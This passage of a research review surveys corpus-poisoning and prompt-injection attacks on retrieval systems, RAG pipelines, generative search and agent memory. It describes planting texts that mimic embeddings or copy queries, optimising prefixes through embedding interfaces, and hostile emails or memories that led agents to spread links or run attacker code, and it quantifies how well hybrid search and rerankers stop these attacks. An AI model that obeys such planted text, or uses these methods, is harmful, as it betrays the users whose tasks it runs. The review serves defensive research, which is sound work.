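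*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a separate method, which takes a real document and produces a different text with nearly the same embedding, so that the new text should appear wherever the original would. The method adjusts the embedding first and then converts it back into words, instead of swapping words one at a time. The resulting texts convey nothing useful, and they do harm by wasting places in the results. GPT-4o-mini judged that between 94% and 99% of them, depending on the dataset, did not answer the query.

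In the main test, the researchers imitated the top-ranked document for each of up to 100 queries per dataset, using an embedding model called SimLM. Word substitution was more successful at reaching the top ten on all six datasets, with 77% against 49% on Natural Questions. The researchers describe the two methods' success as comparable, which is fair for the top 50, where each did better on some datasets. But the top ten matters more, because few systems pass 50 documents to a language model. The new method is faster, at about two minutes per document, and its text scores as much more natural under a language model, which matters against filters that search for gibberish.

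The attack is also fast enough to be useful for training. The researchers used it to generate 7,000 texts and trained SimLM to reject them. This did not harm ordinary search, but it reduced the attack's success by a relative average of only 7.9%, even though the attacker had not adapted to the change.

Both of these attacks work without queries, but they still need documents from the corpus, which Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker can't read. Documents are easier to obtain than other people's queries when the corpus is a public website, but an outsider normally has neither when it consists of a company's internal files.

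### From the laboratory to a deployed system

Full access is realistic when a product uses a published model. Open WebUI, a chat application that people can run on their own computers, used MiniLM by default in the version that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books into it, along with ten hostile passages about Harry that they had made earlier for MS MARCO. The application retrieved at least one hostile passage for 13 of 20 questions, and 7 of its answers turned negative about Harry. Without the optimised text, the hostile message was retrieved once and changed no answers. The passages worked even though the application had cut the books into pieces and often mixed planted text with genuine text.

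Other services keep their embedding model private. An attacker can then build passages against a different model, but these rarely work on the private one unless the two models are closely related, as Contriever and Contriever-MS are.

The queries in these experiments also differ from an agent's. They came from collections of human questions or from a language model imitating a user. An agent writes its own searches and may run several for one task, so the share of queries that retrieve a planted passage does not measure the share of tasks in which the agent would encounter it.

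A deployed system may also combine embedding search with keyword search, remove suspicious documents, or pass the first results to a reranker. Full-access experiments mostly leave these stages out, but they do suggest that planted text would often reach a reranker. When Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted a known topic with ten passages, at least one reached the top 100 for nearly every query on all nine models.

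## Laboratory tests of the ranking stages after the first search

A poisoned document that ranks highly in the similarity search may still have to rank highly in a keyword search, score well with a reranker, or be chosen from the results by a language model. Text that passes one of these stages may fail another.

### Keyword scores

The keyword formula BM25 adds up a contribution from every query word t that occurs in document d:

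BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the corpus average. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The constants k₁ and b are typically 1.2 and 0.75. With these values, a word that occurs once in a document of average length contributes exactly its weight. Two occurrences contribute 1.375 times the weight and ten contribute 1.96 times, but the contribution never reaches 2.2 times the weight, however often the word occurs. Repeating a word therefore soon adds very little, while including another of the query's words adds a new contribution.

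A short passage can't contain the words of many different questions, which helps explain why the passages Zhong and colleagues aimed at a broad range of unseen queries never succeeded against BM25. An attacker who knows the question has a much easier task. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* describes a test with five planted documents per query, each containing the full query and some injected text. Under BM25, at least one planted document reached the top ten for every query on SciFact, a scientific collection of 5,183 documents, and for 87.6% of queries on NFCorpus.

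### How hybrid search combines two rankings

Hybrid search runs a keyword search and an embedding search and merges the results. The raw scores aren't comparable, since cosine similarity stops at 1 and BM25 has no fixed maximum. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each document's position in the lists:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d in list i)

The sum runs over the lists that contain the document, and 60 is the usual constant. A poisoned document that ranks first by embeddings but is absent from the keyword list scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A legitimate document that ranks third in both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.032. Any document in the top 61 of both lists outranks the poisoned one, because 2/121 is slightly more than 1/61.

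This keeps the poisoned document out of the top five only if at least five other documents outscore it, so it can still get in when few legitimate documents fit the query. A poisoned document that ranks first in both lists gets the highest possible score, 2/61.

Another method rescales the embedding and keyword scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query, then takes a weighted average. If embeddings count for 70%, a document with the best embedding score and the worst keyword score gets 0.70. A legitimate document that scores 0.8 on embeddings and 0.6 on keywords gets 0.74.

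### Hybrid search in experiments

The strongest result in favour of hybrid search comes from *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), which uses the weighted average. Each attack planted two documents that work together, and it counted as retrieved only if both reached the top five. The corpus was 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Embedding search returned both documents in 19 of 50 attacks, while hybrid search did not return both in any attack, at any of three weightings. Adding keywords to the planted documents made no difference in 25 further configurations.

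The zero result does not rule out exposure. With embedding search, at least one of the two documents appeared in 72% of attacks, but Thornton gives no comparable figure for hybrid search.

Two other experiments in the same paper are much less favourable. Thornton ran 25 attacks on a 2,000-document sample of Wikipedia, and hybrid search returned both planted documents every time, even though they were optimised only for embeddings. A general encyclopedia probably has few pages on computer security to compete with them. Thornton still counts these attacks as failures, because the planted documents also appeared for harmless queries and so were not stealthy.

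In the other experiment, Thornton optimised the documents for embeddings and keywords together. Hybrid search again returned both documents in all 25 trials at every weighting. The abstract's success rate of 20% to 44% counts only attacks that were also stealthy, so it understates exposure. This test used a sample of 2,000 Security Stack Exchange documents, and Thornton did not run the embedding-only attack on the same sample. Some of the increase may therefore come from weaker competition from other documents.

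Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, found a much smaller benefit from hybrid search. The attack planted one passage for each known question in a collection of 361,000 Natural Questions passages, with Contriever as the embedding model. The planted passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions under embedding search and 79.2% under hybrid search. Qian built each planted passage from the genuine passage that ranked first for the question, so it probably kept many of the words a keyword search would look for.

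Documents that copy the query defeat hybrid search almost completely. In the stress test, exposure under reciprocal rank fusion was 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus, where it was slightly higher than for either search alone. The hybrid's embedding search used latent semantic analysis, an older method based on which words occur together. But a small neural model, tested separately, returned a planted document for at least 98.8% of queries on both collections.

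The attacker does not need the whole query. On 162 longer SciFact queries, planted documents containing two randomly chosen query words reached hybrid search's top ten results 39.5% of the time. With four, about 40% of a query's useful words, they did so 89.5% of the time. Hybrid search therefore works best against planted text that matches the query's embedding but not its words.

### Rerankers

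An embedding model processes a document separately from the query. The usual kind of reranker, called a cross-encoder, processes the query and one document together and produces a single score for the pair, so the score can reflect whether the passage answers the question. Because this takes a separate run of the model for every pair, systems apply the reranker only to a short list, such as the first 100 results. An attacker must first get a document onto that list, which is easier than getting it into the top five, and then get a high score from the reranker.

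Research on fooling neural rankers began with ordinary search. Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas list several such attacks, including PRADA, which replaced words in a document to raise its rank for a known query while trying to preserve the document's meaning. Attackers without access to the ranker typically trained a substitute model to imitate it and attacked the substitute. To succeed, attackers only had to improve a document's position in the results, not change a generated answer.

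Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, measured how a reranker affects attacks on retrieval-augmented generation. They planted five passages for each question, and the reranker chose five of 100 candidate passages. The table shows their results on Natural Questions with Contriever-style embedding search, one small reranker and the language model Llama3-8B. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG are earlier attacks, and the last two rows show the researchers' own attacks.

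| Attack | Share of the five places, no reranker | Share of the five places, reranker | Attack success, no reranker | Attack success, reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without model access | 91% | 24% | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, simpler version | 93% | 1% | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| Coherent prose, without model access | 97% | 56% | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| Coherent prose, tuned to the reranker | 96% | 84% | 82.2% | 72.2% |

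Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in the first two rows to ordinary training on harmless data from the same domain. But they also appended the target question to every candidate before reranking, which removes the advantage an attacker gets from planting a copy of the question. Most systems would not do this, so their rerankers might stop fewer of the older attacks.

The new attacks do better because a reranker favours passages that read as direct, coherent answers, whether or not the answers are true. The tuned version also uses full access to the reranker to change about 1% of the characters. Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that the prose still works against a reranker the attack was not tuned for but the character changes do not help, although they describe the tuned version as transferring well. On MS MARCO, passages tuned to the wrong reranker succeeded 39.4% of the time against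 one reranker and 51.4% against the other, compared with 40.6% and 51.2% for untuned passages.

A reranker helped less in Qian's tests, where it reduced exposure from 84.6% to 73.2%. Hybrid search and a reranker together reduced it to 67.3%. When Qian also optimised the attack for the reranker's score, exposure with the reranker alone rose to 79.4%. An attack optimised for all the stages reached 71.6% against the combination. Each added stage therefore still reduced exposure somewhat when the attacker knew about it. Two larger rerankers cut the original attack's exposure to between 68% and 69%, but Qian did not test an adapted attack against them.

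Systems usually cut long documents into pieces before indexing them, which can also weaken an attack. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the query remained in its best piece. With the smallest pieces they tested, three older attacks typically kept only 30% to 34% of their similarity, while an attack they designed for such systems kept 81%. The loss occurs only when a planted text is longer than one piece, so it matters less for short passages.

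Reordering results for variety does not replace a relevance check. The stress test also included maximal marginal relevance, which penalises candidates that resemble those already chosen. Exposure did not change on either collection, because the method always keeps the highest-scoring candidate and one planted document is enough for exposure. *ProGRank* (2026) instead designs the reranking step to detect poisoned passages, and other defences add a score for how trustworthy the source is.

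### Language models as rankers

A language model can also do the ranking. Some systems train one to score documents individually, while others show a general-purpose model all the candidates and ask it to order them. A chatbot that recommends three products out of ten is in effect ranking them too. When the model reads all the candidates together, the text of one page can influence how the model treats the others, and that text can include instructions.

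Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas took texts optimised against the embedding model SimLM and tested them on RankLLaMA, a language model trained to score documents. RankLLaMA resisted them comparatively well. But the texts were made for a different model and were mostly meaningless, so the result is weak evidence about attacks written for a language model.

Such attacks appeared in 2024. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) describes work by Kumar and Lakkaraju, who appended optimised text to product descriptions, and by Pfrommer and colleagues, who searched for text to raise a page's rank in conversational search. Nestaas and colleagues studied preference manipulation, in which text on a page leads a model to favour the attacker's product. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) uses two of their attacks as baselines. These attacks act on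 pages that the model is already reading. The edits can also cause a page to drop out of the candidates, as Yin, Wang and colleagues found with product recommendations.

*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent test with current AI products. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of rewriting web pages so that they feature more prominently in AI-generated answers. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six pages for each, describing products with identical specifications and almost identical prices. One page was unedited, and the other five were each rewritten using a different method. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then read all six pages and ranked them.

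CORE, which repeatedly revises a page according to how language models rank it, was the most successful method. Its page came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. CORE had an advantage over the other methods because its final round of revisions used rankings from ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text directly instead of visiting the pages, usually preferred the unedited version and ranked CORE's last on average.

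The order of the links also mattered. With equal prices, CORE's page came first for 93.8% of brands on ChatGPT when its link was at the top of the list and 73.8% when it was at the bottom. On Gemini, the figures were 28.8% and 23.8%, compared with 82.5% when the order was random. A preference for early links can't easily explain why both fixed positions did so much worse than random order. Kong and colleagues repeated an identical test on ChatGPT but not on Gemini, so the Gemini figures may be unstable.

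### Page style and visibility in AI answers

Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term generative engine optimisation in a paper that appeared online in 2023 and at a conference in 2024. According to *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), Aggarwal's team found that adding citations to a page ranked fifth among the sources could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 115.1%. One of the team's measures of visibility is the share of the answer's words in sentences that cite the page, and another also accounts for where those sentences appear. The gain is relative, so a 115.1% increase would turn a 4% share into about 8.6%.

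Later work supports the claim that style matters once a model is reading a page. In Kong and colleagues' test, each of the five rewriting methods produced a better average rank than the unedited page for all three products. However, the unedited pages were easy to beat because a program had generated them from templates. One of the five methods was Aggarwal and colleagues' technique of adding statistics. An automatic check flagged all 80 product descriptions written with it for numbers that the specifications did not support, so part of its gain may come from invented evidence.

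The size of the effect is disputed. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, rejects the popular claim that these methods increase visibility by 40%, because the figure is a maximum for one measure in one set-up. The survey finds strong evidence that changing a document already in the model's context can alter its rank or citation, but weak evidence that honest rewriting makes a page easier to find in the long term across several AI search products.

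*C-SEO Bench* (2025) found most of the rewriting methods it tested largely ineffective. Moving a page higher in the model's context, which is the aim of traditional search engine optimisation, worked significantly better. The gains also shrank as more pages adopted the same methods, as one would expect if pages compete for shares of a single answer. Gains measured with one edited page may therefore not last once competitors respond.

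Most of these experiments can't show whether rewriting a page helps it get retrieved because, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out, the standard method keeps the set of candidate documents fixed. Even Kong and colleagues gave the AI products the addresses of the pages, or of a brand page that linked to them, so they tested selection among known pages.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, tested the whole sequence on 171,003 web pages, using BM25, rank fusion, a reranker and a language model that cites its sources. Rewriting the body text increased citation only marginally and often made pages drop out of the search results. Also optimising titles, descriptions and headings reduced the damage.

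Two features of the design make rewriting look worse at the retrieval stage. Kim and colleagues chose target pages that had already reached the language model, so an edit could remove a page from the final list but not bring a new one in. Their first search also used only keywords, and replacing the query's words with synonyms might lower a page's rank less under embedding search. The experiment still shows that an edit can make a page more attractive to a language model but less likely to reach it.

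Retrieval does not guarantee citation either. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) measures how often sources appear among ChatGPT's candidates separately from how often ChatGPT cites them, and finds that the two can differ. The data are observational, so they do not show that appearing in more searches would lead to more citations. A missing citation may not matter to an attacker, since a page can influence an answer that never mentions it.

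## Laboratory attacks through an interface, followed to the agent's actions

An attacker who cannot inspect the embedding model can still try to raise a document's score. The simplest way, if the attacker knows the question, is to copy it into the document. A more laborious way is to send many candidate texts to the embedding model's interface and keep those that score best. Researchers have tested both methods, and several of their experiments also record what the language model then answered or did.

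### Five planted texts for each question

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who picks a question and a false answer to it, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The attacker cannot read the corpus or send anything to the language model. In the version with the least access, the attacker cannot use the embedding model's interface either, so each planted text starts with a copy of the question to raise its retrieval score. The rest of the text is a short passage, written by a language model, that supports the false answer.

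The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions per collection. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave the false answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 91% from MS MARCO and 99% from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Seven other language models gave the false answer to 88% to 98% of questions. Full access to the embedding model did not consistently make the attack more successful, probably because the planted texts already filled 89% to 100% of the top five retrieval results without it.

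Zou and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. On Natural Questions, copies of the question alone took all five places but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The supporting passages alone took 48% of the places and produced the false answer for 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, the passages alone took 99% of the places and produced the false answer every time. The copied question was unnecessary there because a false statement about the subject of a question already resembles the question.

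These success rates depend on the attacker planting as many texts as the system retrieves, so that the language model usually receives only planted texts. When the system retrieved more than five texts, legitimate documents filled the extra places and the success rate fell.

### A single planted text

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allowed the attacker only one text per question. Under this limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 52% to 83% of questions, depending on the collection and which of four GPT models answered. The researchers' own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded for 84% to 98%.

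PoisonedRAG's single text already entered the top five for at least 97% of questions, so retrieval does not explain the gap. The attacks differ in how they deal with the legitimate documents retrieved with them. CorruptRAG presents the correct answer as out of date, so a document that repeats that answer seems to fit the attacker's account. In tests on Natural Questions, when the researchers gave the system more correct texts, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell from 97% to 80%. The attacker has to know the question and its correct answer.

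Other papers have the same aim. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) gives the planted document a self-contained chain of evidence and signs of authority. *ToxicRAG* (2026) is a more recent single-document attack. *Joint-GCG*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, optimises one text for both retrieval and the final answer, but it requires full access to the retriever and the model that writes the answer.

### How plentiful honest answers weaken an attack

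Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini answering the questions. They used five question-answering collections and two enlarged versions of each, made by adding more texts that contained the correct answers. The table shows three of the attacks on Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question. The planted instruction tells the model what to answer.

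| Attack | Measure | Original | Medium enlargement | Large enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Share of top five places | 96% | 48% | 19% |
| PoisonedRAG | Attack success | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction | Share of top five places | 91% | 20% | 8% |
| Planted instruction | Attack success | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, refined version | Share of top five places | 95% | 40% | 17% |
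| CorruptRAG, refined version | Attack success | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Legitimate documents weakened the attacks by pushing planted texts out of the top five and contradicting those that remained. In the medium enlargement, PoisonedRAG's texts still filled almost half of the places, but the attack succeeded for only 11% of questions. CorruptRAG's texts filled fewer places but succeeded for 50%, as one would expect of texts designed to discredit competing answers. Retrieving more documents from the enlarged collections brought in more planted texts but did not make most attacks more successful.

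The enlarged corpus favors the defender because the researchers added correct answers specifically for the questions under attack. Real corpora contain that many good answers for only some questions.

PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original collection was 62%, far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute the difference to the change of language model. Across ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, PoisonedRAG's success rate ranged from 54% to 76%.

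### Optimising a prefix through the interface

An instruction to run a program or email a link usually starts with a much lower retrieval score than a false answer, because it isn't about the subject of the question. Chang and colleagues tried to get such instructions retrieved. Their attacker knows the exact query, can use the embedding model's interface and may add only one item per query. A program repeatedly scores candidate prefixes through the interface and uses the best ones to choose the next candidates. This takes up to 150,000 scores per query, which cost about $0.21 with OpenAI's small embedding model.

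The researchers tested 100 queries in each of 11 collections. The hostile text was an instruction to answer "Yes" to any question. Without a prefix, it never entered the top five in any collection. Copying the query in front of it helped much more in some collections than in others. On ArguAna, where each query is a whole argument averaging 193 words, copying worked for only about 20% of queries.

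The optimised prefix did much better. The table shows how often the planted item entered the top five with the researchers' standard prefix and with a prefix half as long.

| Collection | Subject | Documents | Half-length prefix | Standard prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Web passages | 8.8 million | 35% | 74% |
| FEVER | Checking claims against Wikipedia | 5.4 million | 62% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5.2 million | 80% | 100% |
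| DBPedia | Encyclopedia entries | 4.6 million | 91% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2.7 million | 49% | 99% |
| TREC-COVID | Research on COVID-19 | 0.17 million | 8% | 88% |
| FiQA | Finance | under 0.1 million | 73% | 98% |
| SCIDOCS | Scientific papers | under 0.1 million | 78% | 100% |
| ArguAna | Arguments | under 0.1 million | 17% | 78% |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | under 0.1 million | 99% | 100% |
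| NFCorpus | Biomedicine | under 0.1 million | 100% | 100% |

The standard prefix averages 94.1% over these collections, slightly less than the 95.6% that Chang and colleagues give in their discussion. Longer prefixes typically raised the results on MS MARCO and ArguAna above 80%.

The optimised prefix offers little advantage when the hostile text is already about the right subject. Chang and colleagues repeated the false-answer attack with one planted text and the language model Llama 2. On Natural Questions, the text entered the top five for 56% of questions without a prefix. Copying the question raised this to 99% and the optimised prefix raised it to 100%, and both led to the false answer 58% of the time. On MS MARCO, copying the question produced the false answer for 61% of questions, compared with at most 54% for the optimised prefix.

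### Competition from honest documents

Collection size does not predict these results well. With the half-length prefix, the attack succeeded ten times as often on HotpotQA as on TREC-COVID, although HotpotQA has about 30 times as many documents. TREC-COVID covers a single subject, so a typical query probably has many close matches. Size may still have some effect, since four of the five smallest collections were easy to attack, but ArguAna is also small and was among the hardest.

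Chang and colleagues attribute the failures to competition from legitimate documents. In collections where some attacks failed, the threshold for entering the top five was often higher for the failed queries than for the successful ones, as on MS MARCO.

Some such difference is almost inevitable, because success means passing that threshold. The comparison also can't show what would happen if someone added honest documents to a given collection. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested this, and the planted texts lost most of their places. But they did not optimise their attacks through the interface, so the two studies together do not establish how many honest documents it would take to stop Chang and colleagues' prefix.

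### Different embedding models

On FiQA, Chang and colleagues attacked eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. The attack worked almost every time, and larger or newer models were no safer. Ben-Tov and Sharif likewise found that the choice of model made a large difference only when the attacker did not know the exact query. Knowing the query therefore seems to matter more than which model the system uses, provided the attacker can score texts on that model.

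An attacker who optimises a prefix on the wrong embedding model gets much less reliable results. Prefixes made with one Qwen model worked well on others in the same family, but those made with the smallest Qwen3 model brought the planted item into the top five for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's model. Prefixes made with OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74% and exceeding 60% on every model except Contriever. Chang and colleagues conclude that a successful attacker probably needs to know, or guess well, what kind of embedding model the target uses.

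The models also differed in how much the prefix's position mattered. Moving it from the start of the text to a later position cut the retrieval rate on OpenAI's model from 80% to almost zero. On most of the other models, the moved prefix still worked for more than half of the queries. These tests suggest that the additive assumption in Chang and colleagues' efficiency theorem roughly holds for many embedding models but not for OpenAI's.

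### When the agent writes its own query

In the tests described so far, the system searched with the question the attacker had prepared for. Zou and colleagues also tested PoisonedRAG on an agent that chooses its own search queries, one step at a time. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 72% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 58% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 52% on MS MARCO. These figures alone do not show whether the agent retrieved fewer planted texts or was misled by them less often.

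Rewording a question can reduce retrieval of planted texts. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the questions, the planted texts' share of the top five results fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS MARCO, but stayed at 100% on HotpotQA. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that attacks were also less effective in conversations, where the system rewrites each question using everything said before.

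Chang and colleagues measured retrieval and action together in an agent that searches a mailbox. They used the real emails of one employee of Enron, an American energy company, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions that this employee might often ask. They planted one email per question. One question asked how many deal discrepancies occur daily and which types are most common. The agent shortened this to the search query "deal discrepancies" in some runs and "deal discrepancies report" in others.

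In three of the four single-agent tasks, a planted email containing a copy of the original question still entered the top five every time. In the fourth, drafting and sending a reply, it did so only 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. The email's average similarity to the agent's query was 0.70 in this task and 0.73 to 0.78 in the others. The optimised prefix raised the similarity to 0.77, and the email then entered the top five every time, even though the researchers had made the prefix for the original question.

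These results come from one mailbox and ten questions. Chang and colleagues also tested only embedding search, without keyword search or a reranker.

### From retrieval to action

In a simple question-answering test, getting the hostile text retrieved was nearly enough for the attack to work. One planted document made most of 11 open language models answer "Yes" to almost every question in almost every collection. The mailbox agents were much less predictable. The table shows how often each attack achieved its aim. For the first column of results, the researchers put the hostile text directly into the context. For the other columns, the agent had to retrieve the text, and did so in at least 98% of runs.

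| What the attacker wanted | GPT-4o, text already in context | GPT-4o, optimised prefix | GPT-4o, prefix and copied question | GPT-4o-mini, prefix and copied question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer | 4% | 2% | 16% | 4% |
| An email containing the attacker's link | 77% | 66% | 84% | 74% |
| A copy of the hostile text in that email | 1% | 0% | 18% | 64% |
| The link sent to every contact | 100% | 92% | 98% | 84% |
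| Running the attacker's code, one agent | 2% | 4% | 2% | 22% |
| Running the attacker's code, several agents | 58% | 72% | 80% | 36% |

With the optimised prefix alone, GPT-4o's results ranged from 0% to 92%, so the differences must arise after retrieval. Chang and colleagues observed that GPT-4o was cautious about openly harmful content, such as code that steals login keys, but more willing to complete routine email tasks. Sending a survey link to every contact looks like a routine email task.

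The largest change came when several agents shared the work. GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 2% to 4% of runs as a single agent and in up to 80% as part of a team. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs code trusts what it receives from another agent and never sees the email or the user's request. But they had also adapted the hostile text for the team, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding agents. The rate was already 58% when they placed the text directly in the context, so most of the increase was unrelated to retrieval.

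Text that the agent had to retrieve sometimes succeeded more often than text already in its context. The retrieved version also contained a prefix, and sometimes the user's question, which may have made it look more relevant. The chance that text succeeds once the agent sees it therefore depends partly on what the attacker added to get it retrieved. With only ten questions, and standard deviations of up to 18 percentage points, many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

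GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these success rates are weak evidence of how agents built on current models would behave. The retrieval results should stay relevant for longer because the embedding model does the ranking, although the language model still writes the query.

### Retrieval from an agent's memory

An agent writes much of the memory it searches. AgentPoison, an early attack on such memories introduced by Chen, Xiang and colleagues in 2024, plants false records of past tasks, which the agent retrieves when a new request contains a trigger phrase. Zhang, Xin and colleagues classify the attack as requiring knowledge of the stored records and full access to the embedding model. The user must also include the trigger in the request, which an outsider usually cannot arrange. For their benchmark, Zhang, Xin and colleagues adapted AgentPoison to make a question-answering system refuse to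 answer. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on Natural Questions, but only 5% and 3% of the time on the two enlarged versions.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a weaker attacker. The hostile text appears once, in something the agent reads during an ordinary task. The memory system then selects what to store, and the agent may retrieve it in later tasks. The attacker's aims include getting the agent to make a small bank transfer and to recommend a particular hotel. Pulipaka and colleagues also study hostile text that reaches memory by this indirect route.

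The researchers ran 93 task sequences on each of five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. They compared plain hostile text with versions that another model had revised for each memory system. The table gives percentages of all tasks after the agent first read the text.

| Memory system | Plain text: retrieved | Plain text: aim achieved | Revised text: retrieved | Revised text: aim achieved |
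|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 93% | 44% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 93% | 30% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 72% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 72% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 31% | 9% |

Differences in how the systems store and search their memories help explain the retrieval rates. Four of the five stored the plain text, or something derived from it, in nearly every sequence. Mem0 did so in only 61% of sequences, perhaps because it reduces each session to short facts. Graphiti stored the text but returns only facts about how people and things are related. In one banking example the researchers inspected, the instruction was missing from those facts.

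Revising the text raised success mainly by making the agent more likely to obey it. With Letta, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of retrievals that achieved the attacker's aim rose from 24% to 64%, so the overall success rate rose from 15% to 46%. Success also depended on the language model. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Letta retrieved the revised text for every later task, but the agent achieved the attacker's aim in only 15% of them.

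Competition from harmless material also weakened these attacks. In another test, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues first filled each memory with about 48 ordinary conversations. Letta's retrieval rate fell to 8%, from 56% on the same mixed tasks without those conversations, and the attack never achieved its aim. The rates for A-MEM and Memora each fell by more than 30 percentage points, to 38% and 44%. Agents using either of these two were still about as likely to act on the text once they had retrieved it. With Memora, the attack succeeded in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the sequences, because each sequence gave it many chances.

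One poisoned memory can also lead to others. When the agent acts on it, the memory system may record that action as a new entry, and later searches can find both. The attacker supplied only one text, but with plain text, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained hostile material included such later entries, depending on the system. With revised text, the range was 37% to 63%.

Some poisoned memories reach the model without ranking highly themselves. Memora extracts short facts from each session and links them to a fuller record of the session, called an episode. In one case, its search returned 12 facts and then added the seven episodes linked to them. The poisoned episode was not among the search results, but it entered the context because a harmless fact was linked to it. A check of only the search results would have missed it.

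## Measurements of what agents search for and which pages come back

An attacker on the open web usually doesn't know the user's question or the searches an agent will run to answer it. Several studies from 2026 recorded agents' searches and the pages they returned, mostly without any attack. The exact wording of the queries was very hard to predict, but some of the returned pages were easier to predict.

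### The wording of an agent's queries

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When a chatbot searched the web, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok, and some prompts led to far more than ten. Nearly 80% of prompts contained more than 20 words, while almost all queries had fewer than 15. Some query words that were not in the prompt came from earlier in the conversation and from previous search results, neither of which an outsider normally sees.

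Models also differ in how often they search at all, and a planted web page can't affect an answer that involves no search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3 used search on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* reports the results of asking ChatGPT 80 questions, 20 times each. In the runs with visible queries, the fast "Instant" versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 never searched with the user's exact words. For questions in Chinese, about two thirds of the runs used only English queries. An attacker who copies a likely question into a page may therefore be matching text that the search engine never receives, although the copy can still score well if the search compares meanings.

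The same question leads to different queries each time. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, repeatedly sent 651 questions about home internet service to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model with web search. They measured overlap as the number of items two runs share divided by the number of distinct items across the two runs. For example, two runs that return ten pages each and share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 33%. The queries from two runs on the same day overlapped by 2.7%. On average, the model kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and added a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%.

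Measuring exact overlap understates how predictable agents are, because two queries can mean nearly the same thing in different words. *ITER* (2026) examines 26,482 recorded tasks by the research agent Tongyi-DeepResearch. Consecutive queries within a task had an average cosine similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.237 for queries from different tasks. Later searches also returned fewer new documents. On average, 7.6 of the ten documents from the second search were new, but only 3.9 were from the eighth search onwards. These figures describe repetition within a task, so they don't show how similar the searches would be if another user asked the same question.

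### How often the same pages return

When ChatGPT answered the same question 20 times, between 41% and 45% of the addresses it retrieved appeared in only one run, and another 8% to 9% appeared in at least 14 runs. According to *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, the average overlap between two runs was about 30% for exact addresses and 40% for websites. ChatGPT often returned to the same site but retrieved a different page. A single page is therefore a less reliable target than a whole site, but an ordinary user can seldom add text to more than a few of a site's pages.

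How often agents use a page also changes over time. Chen and Koudas recorded citations daily for 90 days and compared how often pages on the same website were cited in different two-week periods. For ChatGPT, how often pages were cited in one period accounted for 40% of the variation between pages two weeks later and 14% ten weeks later. The figures for Gemini were 47% and 29%. A page that an agent uses heavily one month may therefore be used much less a few months later.

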